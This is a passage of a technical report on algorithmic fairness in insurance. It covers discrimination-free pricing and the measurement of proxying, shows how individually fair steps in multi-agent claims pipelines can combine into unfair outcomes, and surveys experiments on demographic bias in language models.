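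The correction has drawbacks. In territory 1 of the worked example, the discrimination-free price is $60 above the average cost of the people who live there, so a rival could undercut it. In territory 2, it is $60 below the average cost. Total income may also fall short of claims. If group B's expected cost in territory 2 were $800 instead of $700, claims would average $590 per customer, but discrimination-free prices of $500 and $650 would bring in an average of only $575. The simplest remedy is to raise every price by the same percentage, here about 2.6%.

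Removing a protected attribute and its proxy effects also makes prices less accurate for individuals. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, measured this by comparing prices with the true best estimates in simulated health insurance data, with gender as the protected attribute. Most of the loss of accuracy came from leaving gender out, and removing the proxying as well made the loss about 25% larger.

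*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) corrects a price another way, by reweighting the probabilities behind it so that the price no longer responds to the protected attribute. In the paper's example, the resulting premium for the riskiest customers is higher than even the best estimate for men, the riskier group. An insurer that promises to remove proxying therefore still has to specify which correction it will use.

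### Measuring proxying in a fitted model

Abootalebi and colleagues measure proxying by separating two uses of the same information. For two groups, coded 0 and 1, let h(x) be the probability that a customer with characteristics x belongs to group 1. They define

ν(x, x′) = μ(x, 0) + h(x′) × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)].

Here x determines the expected costs, and x′ is used only to infer the group. If x and x′ are the same, the result is the unaware price. Changing x with x′ held fixed gives the direct effect, and changing x′ with x held fixed gives the proxy effect.

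In the worked example, moving from territory 1 to territory 2 raises the probability of belonging to group B from 0.2 to 0.8. Group B costs $200 more in either territory, so the proxy effect is 0.6 × 200 = $120 and the direct effect is the remaining $100. For a continuous variable such as age, the method uses derivatives. The proxy effect is then the rate at which the probability of belonging to group B changes with age, multiplied by the cost difference between the groups. For categories, the method averages the effects along a path from one customer profile to another, so that the proxy and direct effects add up exactly to the change in price.

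The method found little proxying for gender in two real datasets. One contains 100,000 car insurance policies from a 2015 pricing game. Expected claims for material damage were about 33% lower for women than for comparable men, but age, the best available predictor of gender, was a weak one. The proxy effect of age was much smaller than its direct effect at every age. Redrawing the policyholders' genders to make the link with age about ten times as strong also increased the proxy effects about tenfold, though the direct effects still dominated.

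The other set covers about 172,600 European policyholders and has eleven rating factors, whose meaning the researchers had to conceal. Together the factors predicted gender correctly 58% of the time. The researchers changed one factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One influential category lowered predicted claims directly, but customers in it were also more likely to be women, which raised the predictions slightly. Proxying there tended to reduce the price differences between men and women.

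*A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) measures the problem in dollars per customer. Its "proxy vulnerability" is the unaware price, which merely omits the protected attribute, minus the discrimination-free price, which the paper calls the "aware" premium. A positive figure means that a customer would pay too much under the unaware price. In the worked example, the figure is −$60 in territory 1 and +$60 in territory 2.

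They applied it to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The sensitive attribute was a low credit score, which they treated as a sign of economic hardship. About 40% of the sample had one. Proxying would give many customers a small rebate but could overcharge a minority by 15–30%. The worst-affected segment was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. These drivers made up under 2% of the portfolio, and their average premium was $536 with proxying and $468 without it. An average for the whole portfolio would hide this, because the overcharges and rebates cancel out.

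The Québec data also show the difference between proxying and disparity. Côté and colleagues calculated a distance between the premiums of people with low and high credit scores. The distance was 117 when the model used credit score, 63 when the model omitted it, and 50 after they removed the proxying. Only a premium designed to equalise the two groups brought the distance close to zero, and that premium used the credit score directly.

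Results for ethnicity are more worrying than those for gender. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (2026), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues define a set of prices that avoid proxying and measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far an actual price lies from the nearest one. The unaware prices in the worked example would score about 0.30. They also found substantial proxying for one ethnic group in real insurance data and identified the variables behind it.

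These studies cover different attributes, products and countries, so they don't support a single estimate of how large proxying usually is. Mathematically, its size should also vary between insurers, because two insurers with identical best-estimate prices can still differ in proxying if their customers differ.

### Two flags that reveal nothing separately

The formulas treat X as one body of information. In a pipeline, several agents may each hold a piece of it.

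Suppose an intake agent and a document agent each report a yes/no flag on every claim. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and each flag is "yes" for exactly half of each group. The two flags agree for 80% of group A but only 20% of group B. A rule then sends every claim with mismatched flags to fraud review.

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Flags differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 400 | 200 |
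| Group B | 100 | 100 | 800 |

Anyone who sees a single flag learns nothing about the claimant's group. A component test of either agent would find 500 "yes" flags in each group and an adverse impact ratio of 1.0. But the rule refers 200 members of group A and 800 of group B for review. If avoiding review is the favourable outcome, the ratio for group B is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A person who saw both flags could guess the claimant's group correctly 80% of the time.

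Something similar could happen with names. One agent could report whether the last word of the name on the claim form falls in the first half of the alphabet, and the other could do the same for the name on an invoice. Claimants from a culture that puts the family name first may have their names in different orders on the two documents. Each flag could then be evenly split in every group, even though mismatches between the two flags were concentrated among those claimants.

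Information theory gives the general rule. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. For flags F and G and group D,

I(F, G; D) = I(F; D) + I(G; D | F).

The last term is the information G adds about the group once F is known. It can be positive even when G alone provides no information about the group. In this example, F and G each provide zero bits about the group, but together they provide about 0.28 of the one bit needed to identify it with certainty. If the flags always agreed for group A and never agreed for group B, the pair would identify everyone's group.

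A component test of the referral rule could catch the problem only if the tester uses real pairs of flags. A tester might instead generate artificial claims and set each flag to "yes" at random half the time, which matches the true rate for each flag in each group. The flags would then differ for about 500 of every 1,000 claimants in both groups, and the rule would pass.

The referral figures do not by themselves establish proxy discrimination. If mismatched claims are more often fraudulent, and equally so in both groups, knowing a claimant's group does not help predict fraud once the flags are known. The formulas would then give a large disparity but no proxying. But if the insurer built the rule from records of past investigations that concentrated on group B, recorded fraud would be higher in group B even among claims with the same flags. A mismatch would then predict recorded fraud partly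 by indicating the claimant's group.

### Why screening variables one by one fails

If an insurer tried to prevent proxying by dropping every variable whose correlation with race exceeds a limit, it would keep both flags, because each has zero correlation with race. Côté and colleagues warn that as insurers collect more data, combinations of variables become more likely to reveal protected traits.

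Checking pairs is not enough either, because one can construct three flags that together reveal the group even though any two of them reveal nothing about it. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in total.

A more practical check is to give one model everything the agents hand over and see how well it predicts the protected attribute. The model has to allow for combinations of inputs, because a standard logistic regression that adds up a separate contribution from each flag would do no better than chance in the two-flag example. Abootalebi and colleagues used such an additive model to predict gender from the eleven rating factors, so their result may miss information that lies only in combinations. The Québec study used boosted decision trees, which can detect combinations.

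Screening out variables that correlate with ethnicity can also remove legitimate predictors. Diabetes, for example, is more common in some ethnic groups, but it also directly predicts health costs. The discrimination-free formula keeps the effect of diabetes on costs within each group and removes only the part of the price that comes from inferring ethnicity. A person's native language, by contrast, may predict little apart from ethnicity, but its correlation with ethnicity would not distinguish it from diabetes.

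### The need for protected data

To calculate μ(x, d) for discrimination-free pricing, an insurer needs to know which customers belong to which group, but many insurers don't collect this information and customers may not want to give it. The researchers who proposed the formula call this "an apparent paradox" in their later paper.

The insurer needs the protected attribute when it fits the model, but not when it prices a new customer. In the worked example, once the insurer has calculated its prices of $500 and $600, it only has to ask where a customer lives.

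An insurer may need the protected attribute for only some of its past customers to calculate discrimination-free prices. Lindholm and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both the costs for each group and the probability that a customer belongs to each. The average of the group costs, weighted by those probabilities, has to fit the actual claims, so customers whose gender is missing still help to train the network. On 100,000 simulated policies, this method gave more accurate discrimination-free prices than a conventional network whenever gender was known for less than half of the customers. Accuracy fell only mildly as that share dropped to 10%. The method cannot compensate for having very few members of a group in the portfolio.

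Another approach keeps the attribute away from the insurer. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) propose that a trusted third party hold deliberately inaccurate records of it. Suppose each record in territory 1 has a 90% chance of being correct. Customers recorded as A would have average costs of about $405, and those recorded as B about $538. Because the third party knows the error rate, it can calculate the true averages of $400 and $600 without knowing any individual's group for certain.

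Adding more noise improves privacy but makes the prices less accurate. In simulations, accuracy fell slightly when the share of correct records dropped from 90% to 80%, and more sharply when it dropped to 70%. If nobody knows the error rate, the third party has to estimate it, which requires some customers whose group is certain. Someone must also collect the attribute. Insurers can instead predict it from names or census data, but Côté and colleagues don't consider this a substitute for the real information.

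In a pipeline, one vendor may hold the intake flag and another the document flag. Even with perfect data on group membership, each could apply the discrimination-free formula to its own flag and find nothing to correct. To detect the problem, the insurer or a third party has to combine both flags and the protected attribute in one dataset.

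## Mathematical evidence: why fair steps can form an unfair chain

In the two-flag example, neither flag revealed a claimant's group until a rule compared them. Steps that make decisions can also produce unfair results together, depending on how the insurer joins them. A claim may have to pass several checks in a row, get a second chance after a refusal, or go to one of two agents. Researchers call joining decisions in these ways composition, and have studied it mostly in hiring, college admissions and advertising. The insurance cases below and their figures are invented.

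### Checks in a row

Suppose an insurer pays a claim on the same day only if it passes an intake check, a coverage check and a fraud check. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be group A's pass rates, each counted among the claims that reach that check, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be group B's. The share of A's claims that pass all three is a₁ × a₂ × a₃, so the overall adverse impact ratio is

(b₁ × b₂ × b₃) / (a₁ × a₂ × a₃) = (b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂) × (b₃/a₃).

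The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at the separate checks, no matter how many checks there are or how they work.

If group A passes each of three checks at a rate of 90% and group B at 81%, each check has a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But of 1,000 claims from each group, the insurer pays 729 of A's and 531 of B's on the same day, a ratio of 0.73. Two checks that just meet the threshold, at 0.80 each, give a combined ratio of 0.64. Even five checks at 0.95 each give a combined ratio of 0.77, which is below the threshold.

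The rule covers only steps that can stop a case. In Allianz's seven-agent system, the coverage and weather checks appear to be such steps, but the agent that oversees data security does not.

The rule also requires each ratio to come from the cases that reach the check. A vendor is more likely to test its product on a general sample of claims. Suppose two checks each pass 80% of both groups in that kind of test. In group A, the same 20% of claims fail both checks, perhaps because people who lack receipts also lack proof of address. In group B, a different 20% fails each check. Then 80% of A's claims and 60% of B's pass both, and the overall ratio is 0.75, although each vendor correctly reported 1.0. Among the claims that reach the second check, A's pass rate is 100% and B's is 75%, so a test on those claims would have shown the whole gap.

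### When equal opportunity survives two stages

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which a chain of hiring decisions preserves equal opportunity. An employer first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. Suppose that qualified minority applicants have at least 1 + ε times the chance of qualified majority applicants at the first stage, and at least 1 + δ times at the second. Their overall chance is then at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times that of qualified majority applicants, because a qualified person's chance of being hired is the chance of an interview multiplied by the chance of a job offer after an interview. If both stages treat qualified people in the two groups exactly alike, so does the whole process.

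The proof needs three conditions:

1. The first stage is fair to people who are qualified for the *final* outcome.
2. The second stage is fair among the qualified people who got through the first.
3. Nobody can succeed at the second stage without passing the first.

A chain of gates meets the third condition by design, and an insurer can test the second. The first is difficult to meet because each stage usually defines "qualified" differently. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills for the job but a poor résumé, because nobody advised her how to write one. An interview stage could be perfectly fair to people with good résumés and still exclude her.

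An intake agent could do the same to valid claims. Suppose groups A and B each file 100 valid claims, and 90 of A's and 60 of B's come with complete documents. The agent passes every complete claim and rejects the rest, so by its own standard it treats the groups identically. The next step pays every valid claim it receives, so the insurer pays 90% of A's valid claims and 60% of B's.

No later step can repair this. The payment step already pays all 60 of the claims from B that reach it, and it could equalise the rates only by refusing 30 valid claims from A. Bower and colleagues make the same point about an employer who interviews only one or two minority candidates. Comparing the intake agent's decisions with the claims' actual validity would reveal the problem, but an insurer often never learns whether the claims it rejected at intake were valid.

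### Second chances and repeated checks

Group averages can hide differences that matter only once a decision is repeated. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give an example in which every member of group B has a 0.75 chance of success. In group A, half the members have a chance of 0.5 and the other half are certain to succeed, so A's average is also 0.75. A household might apply to two insurers and need only one offer, or a claim might have to pass two checks. If the two results are independent, the averages become:

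| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At least one success in two | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| Success in both | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

Group B does better when passing one check is enough and worse when both are required. The second check creates a gap because the first has changed who is left. Two-thirds of A's remaining members are certain to pass, so A's pass rate at the second check is 83%, against 75% for B. A third identical check lowers the ratio of B's overall pass rate to A's to 0.42 / 0.56, or 0.75. A component test on all customers would give each check a ratio of exactly 1.0.

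Independence is a strong assumption. If two checks rely on the same language model and the same file, they will probably make many of the same errors, and the second will change less than these figures suggest.

Dwork and Ilvento regard the gap in the "at least one" row as something of a technicality. Individual chances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become 0.75, 0.94 and 1, so everyone is closer together than before, although the group averages have separated. Requiring success in both is worse, because the chances become 0.25, 0.56 and 1, and people who were 25 percentage points apart are now up to 44 apart.

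A little algebra gives the general pattern for individual fairness. Take two people whose chances at each attempt are p and q, with p the larger. After two attempts, the gap between them is

- (p − q)(2 − p − q) if one success is enough, which is wider than the original gap when p + q is less than 1;
- (p − q)(p + q) if they need both, which is wider when p + q is more than 1.

Second chances therefore widen gaps between people who are unlikely to pass a given check, while repeated checks widen gaps between people who are likely to pass. In claims handling, repeated checks are probably the greater concern, because most claims pass most checks. Two claimants with pass rates of 95% and 85% are 10 points apart at one check. Their chances of passing three independent checks are 86% and 61%, a gap of 24 points.

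Dwork and Ilvento proved a useful guarantee for cases where one success is enough. If a set of fair deciders gives everyone at least an even chance of a success, and the combined result is fair, then adding another fair decider keeps it fair as long as the new one also gives everyone at least an even chance. If someone's chance is below even, the gap between two people's chances of succeeding at least once can grow with more attempts before it shrinks. For people with chances of 0.1 and 0.5 on each attempt, the gap exceeds the original 40 percentage points from the second attempt to the eighth, then falls below it as both people approach certain success.

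All of this assumes everyone gets the same number of attempts. Students who can afford more application fees apply to more colleges, which raises their chance of getting in somewhere even if every college is fair. A claimant who contests a refusal also gets another attempt. If each review of a valid claim succeeds 60% of the time, a claimant who would contest a refusal has an 84% chance of payment, compared with 60% for one who would not. A vague refusal letter could create this gap between groups if people in one group were less likely to contest it.

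### Two agents competing for one case

Two agents may select the same case when only one can have it. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a job advertiser and a seller of household goods bid for the only advertising space on a web page. In a claims pipeline, a verification agent and a fast-payment agent might select the same claim, with verification taking priority.

Consider two claimants, U and V, who are equally suitable for fast payment. The fast-payment agent therefore gives them the same chance of selection, p′. The verification agent selects U with probability p_u and V with probability p_v. These may legitimately differ, for instance because V has just changed address. A claimant gets fast payment only if the verification agent leaves the claim alone, so the chances are:

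- for U, (1 − p_u) × p′
- for V, (1 − p_v) × p′

The difference between U's and V's chances of fast payment is (p_v − p_u) × p′. It should be zero because U and V are equally suitable, but it is zero only if p_u = p_v or nobody gets fast payment. With p_u = 0.1, p_v = 0.4 and p′ = 0.8, U has a 72% chance of fast payment and V has a 48% chance.

Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1 extends this to any rule for settling conflicts, including a random one. For any two tasks, there are deciders that are individually fair on their own but unfair when they compete. The only requirement is that, under each task's measure of similarity, at least one pair of people is neither identical nor completely different.

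This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often real systems contain such deciders or how large the resulting unfairness is. If p_u and p_v were 0.10 and 0.11, the gap would be less than one percentage point. Dwork and Ilvento believe the problem is common in practice, and cite a small simulation and field studies of online advertising. No comparable theorem or simulation measures how often it occurs in insurance. The theorem therefore shows that an insurer's pipeline can be unfair even if every component is fair, but not that any particular pipeline is unfair.

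In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) extend the same conclusion to systems where one language model's output becomes another's input. They acknowledge that they did not develop their analysis mathematically, so it offers a plausible application of the conclusion but no new proof.

Competition can also prevent a correction for a broad group from helping some of its members. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, the seller of household goods outbids the job advertiser for new mothers. The job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. Women as a group now see it as often as men do, but the extra views go to women who are not new mothers. Similarly, an insurer could raise fast-payment rates for a whole ethnic group and leave recent immigrants within it no better off if their cases still went to verification first.

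### Sending each case to the better decider

Sending each case to either software or a person, whichever is more likely to get it right, can still create a gap between groups. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) show this with four cases in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. In insurance terms, suppose there are four equally common kinds of claim, two from each group, all valid.

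| Claim | AI agent | Human handler | Better decider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Pays | Refuses | Agent | Paid |
| A2 | Refuses | Pays | Handler | Paid |
| B1 | Pays | Pays | Either | Paid |
| B2 | Refuses | Refuses | Either | Refused |

On their own, the agent and the handler each pay half of each group's valid claims, so both have an equal-opportunity gap of zero. After routing, the insurer pays all of A's valid claims and half of B's, so the gap is one half.

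The two deciders make mistakes on different claims from group A, so at least one of them is right on each claim. They make the same mistake on group B, where both pay B1 and refuse B2, so no routing rule can change B's result. Any rule that makes the system more than 50% accurate must therefore favour group A.

Nobody in group B is worse off than before, but that is a weak defence of the arrangement for claims, because the insurer owes the money on B2 whatever happens to group A. Preventing such a gap requires changing one of the deciders. To predict it, the insurer would need to know how much the two deciders' errors overlap in each group, which separate tests of the agent and the handler don't measure.

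### Fair queues and fair months

Routing can produce a gap in approval rates even if every queue treats the groups identically. Suppose a fast queue approves 90% of claims from both groups and a slow queue approves 50% from both. If 80% of A's claims and 20% of B's go to the fast queue, the insurer approves 82% of A's claims and 58% of B's, a ratio of 0.71. As with the earlier postcode rule, a component test of the triage step would detect the unequal routing, but an insurer that regards triage as routine administration might test only the two queues.

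The same arithmetic applies if the queues are months. An insurer might approve 90% of each group's applications in January, when most come from group A, and 50% in February, when most come from group B after a storm in a district where that group lives. Each monthly report would show parity. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the extreme case, in which every period has zero bias but the combined bias is arbitrarily close to the maximum. This happens if the system accepts everyone while nearly all applicants come from one group, then rejects everyone while nearly all come from the other. Parity carries over if each period contains equal numbers from both groups, but the paper also proves that falling one case short of that balance can break the guarantee. Real applications rarely arrive in equal numbers, so an insurer that changes its thresholds during the year needs to combine the results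 from before and after each change.

### Choosing a group and then comparing its members

Some steps compare cases with one another. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that chooses a team and later promotes its best performer. Similar candidates may have equal chances of joining a team, but their chances of promotion depend on their teammates. If the company usually puts minority employees in teams with a more qualified majority colleague, few of them will be promoted. The company might do this out of malice, or because it wants every minority employee to have a mentor.

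A claims pipeline could work in a similar way. Suppose triage groups claims into batches of ten, and an agent picks the best-documented claim in each batch for same-day payment. Two equally well-documented claims have different chances of being picked if one is in a batch with handwritten notes and the other is in a batch with professional loss reports. The agent is fair within every batch, and triage may give every claim the same chance of entering a batch. But if triage sorts claims by district, and group B's households live near offices that file professional reports, group B's claims will seldom be picked.

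There is no limit to how unfair a chain of fair steps can be. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues divide everyone into fixed cohorts and select one at random. If one particular cohort is selected, all its members get a score of 1. If any other cohort is selected, its members get 0. Everyone has an equal chance of selection if the cohorts are equally likely, and everyone within a selected cohort gets the same score. An auditor who checks the two stages separately will find nothing wrong, even though one person can get a 1 whenever they are selected while a nearly identical person always gets a 0.

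Even a test of final outcomes can understate the problem. Suppose two similar customers each have a 10% chance that an agent will select them for a discount review. Once selected, one has a 90% chance of a discount and the other has a 10% chance. Their overall chances of a discount are 9% and 1%, and this eight-point gap would pass a test that tolerates ten points. Among customers who reach the review, the gap is 80 points. Dwork and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the setting. The overall chance may be enough if the steps follow each other quickly and only the final result matters. If selection matters in itself, as when someone takes a job in the hope of promotion, the comparison among those selected is more important.

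Narrowing the options early can also limit what later steps can achieve. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, studied systems that recommend jobs. A retrieval step first cuts a very large list to a few hundred jobs, several models then score them, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the top job. If retrieval leaves out the jobs that suit one group, accurate scoring can't bring them back. Using the same weights for everyone can cause a further gap if the groups have different priorities, for example if one cares more about how attractive a job sounds and the other about how well it fits their background. The theorem on weights gives an upper limit for this gap, so it identifies possible causes but doesn't predict the gap's size. An insurer's marketing agent that shortlists three policies for a pricing agent to rank would raise the same questions.

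### A simulation with 200 credit components

The most recent result, from Santander's AI laboratory, concerns lending. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) considers two groups with the same true creditworthiness. One group has "thin files", meaning short credit records, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and approves the applicant if the result is above a threshold.

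Suppose two applicants both have an estimated score of 0.60, the threshold is 0.50, and the penalty is 0.3 times the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, their final scores are 0.54 and 0.45, and only the first is approved. The local control requires equal treatment of applicants with the same final score, and every component passes it on every decision.

In the simulation, 200 components responded to a shared signal about portfolio losses by becoming more averse to uncertainty. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component violated the local control. A monitor that restricted components when the overall gap exceeded 5 points held the gap at 5.2.

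The size of the increase depends on the settings the researchers chose, and they state that it does not estimate real effects in lending. The monitor was also idealised, since it measured the gap directly, without delay or errors in the group labels. The very weak local control is a more basic limitation, because any component that applies its threshold consistently will pass, however much the penalty hurts one group. Comparing approval rates at a single component would probably have revealed the disparity without a test of the whole system. The result is therefore weaker evidence about composition than Dwork and Ilvento's theorems, whose components meet a demanding standard of fairness. It is better evidence about a compliance programme that checks only for consistent procedure. Such a programme at a home insurer could miss a growing penalty for households with few records, especially if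 several agents became more cautious after the same bad year.

### Unequal steps that cancel out

Composition can also make a system look fairer than its parts. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants for two jobs, with 20 interviews. The employer gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview, so on average it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants. It then gives the minority interviewees a third of the majority's chance of a job. The expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, or 2% of each group. Reversing the two steps gives the same result. The pipeline has an adverse impact ratio of 1.0, although each stage would fail a component test.

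An insurer should be wary of relying on such a result. If the agents use customers' race to make these adjustments, each still commits disparate treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a similar problem inside a single model, where a group gains from one feature and loses from another. The totals match, but the model still applies different reasoning to individuals because of their group. Cancellation is also fragile. If the employer dropped only the first adjustment, minority applicants would be a third as likely to be hired as majority applicants.

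A failed component test doesn't always indicate disparate treatment. An intake agent might pass fewer of group B's claims because it can't read a common type of document, and a human might then recover exactly those claims. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components can't safely establish whether a system is fair.

### Designs that preserve fairness

The simplest remedy when agents compete is to remove the competition. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a school that offers free breakfast at the same time as a preparation class for a college entrance test could give students a bagged breakfast to take to class. Similarly, an insurer could pay small claims immediately and verify them later.

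If the conflict is unavoidable, Dwork and Ilvento's *RandomizeThenClassify* preserves individual fairness. The system picks one task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and runs only the decider for that task. If it picks fast payment with probability s, the chances of fast payment for U and V are s × p′_u and s × p′_v, where p′_u and p′_v are their chances when the fast-payment agent runs on its own. The gap between them is s times the original gap, so it can't be larger. The deciders need no retraining, and their owners don't have to cooperate.

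The method can reduce the chances of both fast payment and verification. In the verification example, picking each task half the time would give both claimants a 40% chance of fast payment, which is lower than either had before. Picking fast payment 90% of the time would give both a 72% chance, but the chance of verification would fall from 10% to 1% for U and from 40% to 4% for V, a drop few insurers would accept in a fraud control.

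Limited places create another problem. If an insurer can make only 50 same-day payments, handling claims in order of arrival favours people who file early. In *PermuteThenClassify*, the system shuffles the whole list, applies a fair decider to each claim in turn, and stops when the places are full. If the remaining claims are only enough to fill the remaining places, it accepts them all. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the result is individually fair. But the insurer would have to wait for the day's claims before choosing, or at least know how many there will be. They also proved that if the number is unknown and the order could be as unfavourable as possible, no method can fill the places in an individually fair way.

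When a later stage compares cases with one another, Dwork and colleagues put the safeguard in the earlier stage. Similar people should have similar chances of being placed in each kind of comparison group, as well as similar chances of selection. Assigning claims to batches at random would be a simple way to do this. Their more flexible constructions require only a description of the scoring rules that the later stage may use, so that stage can change its rule within those limits without a redesign of the earlier one. This would help an insurer that updates its agents at different times.

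A more ambitious approach is to design the steps together. Charusaie and Samadi calculate the classifier and the routing rule jointly, subject to a limit on the gap between groups. On two public datasets, on criminal reoffending and income, their method violated such limits less than the methods they compared it with. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) does something similar for a prediction followed by an allocation of resources. Suppose an insurer predicts how much each household would benefit from an adjuster's time after a storm, and the model underestimates the benefit for a disadvantaged group. A rule that equalises the predicted benefits may overcompensate that group. If the insurer instead corrects the predictions and maximises total benefit, the group may still get too little, because the other group may contain more people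 who would benefit greatly. Wang and Chen therefore train the predictor on its accuracy, the difference in accuracy between groups, and the fairness of the resulting allocation.

Joint design requires someone who can change at least the parts of the system that interact. An insurer that buys its triage agent from one vendor and its fraud check from another may control only the order in which the two tools run and the rule that combines their results.

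## Experiments with language models and multi-agent systems

The composition theorems show that a chain of individually fair steps can be unfair, but not how language models treat real cases. Researchers usually test this by giving a model two versions of one case that differ only in a signal of the person's group, such as a name. The signal affects the model's answers if they differ consistently between the versions, and by more than they vary when the model is given the same version twice. Most of these experiments concern hiring, mortgages or social care, not insurance.

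### Clues that remain without a name

Deleting names from a document does not hide the writer's ethnicity or gender from a language model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 40 versions of each of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore by adding languages, school activities, voluntary work and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Although no version included a name, the models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and they could infer gender from hobbies and activities.

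The added details also affected the scores. All versions of a résumé had the same qualifications, and the researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language, so a fair model would have scored the versions equally. The 18 models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation before the score made the disparities worse in some models. However, the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and a real claimant's letter may contain fewer clues that point the same way.

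In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently influenced models' answers on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries.

### Mortgage decisions with and without a gap

Mortgage underwriting is the closest well-studied task to insurance underwriting. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It paired each application with a version that kept the applicant's income, debts and loan but replaced the neighbourhood with a mostly White one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. No prompt included the applicant's race.

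Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application noticeably more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of it adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood.

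Mistral's decisions were almost equal, but its reasons differed. Among the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information. In a pipeline, one agent would hand such reasons to the next, and "Other" would lead to a vague refusal letter.

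Fairness instructions had mixed effects. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling them to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap for both Llama models.

These results are limited evidence about proxies because the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. The models did not have to infer it, and an insurer could delete that field. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. All four models are small, and the researchers did not use the prompt format each was trained on.

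In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no gap in a similar task. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications matched on credit score, income and loan, and gave one applicant in each pair a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Their main model, Gemma-3-12B, approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. Its internal activations still differed by name, so the model had registered the signal even though its decisions were equal.

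They repeated their core tests on two other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in the neighbourhood study. The gap therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A name may be a weaker signal than a stated minority percentage, or a model may rely less on such signals when it has a credit score. The two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

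### Noise that looks like bias

An early draft of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) described a large disparity that was mostly noise. The study gave four models otherwise identical profiles with names from six combinations of race and gender, and collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the draft, the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, which looked like substantial bias.

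But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected spreads are about 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, a ratio of 2.25, so an unbiased model would appear to have a disparity more than twice the noise. The fair comparison is with the spread across six runs of the same prompt.

After this correction, groups differed consistently only in some of the hiring tests. The differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between runs, and names associated with White men scored lowest. In one condition, the model was prompted to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, but this was a single call to one model, so the benchmark does not test handoffs between agents.

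### What a summary passes on

Language models' summaries can differ by gender even when the records are otherwise identical. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, created a version of each with the gender changed, and had four models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's.

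Gemma's summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out. An agent assessing a disability claim from the woman's summary would be unable to recover those details.

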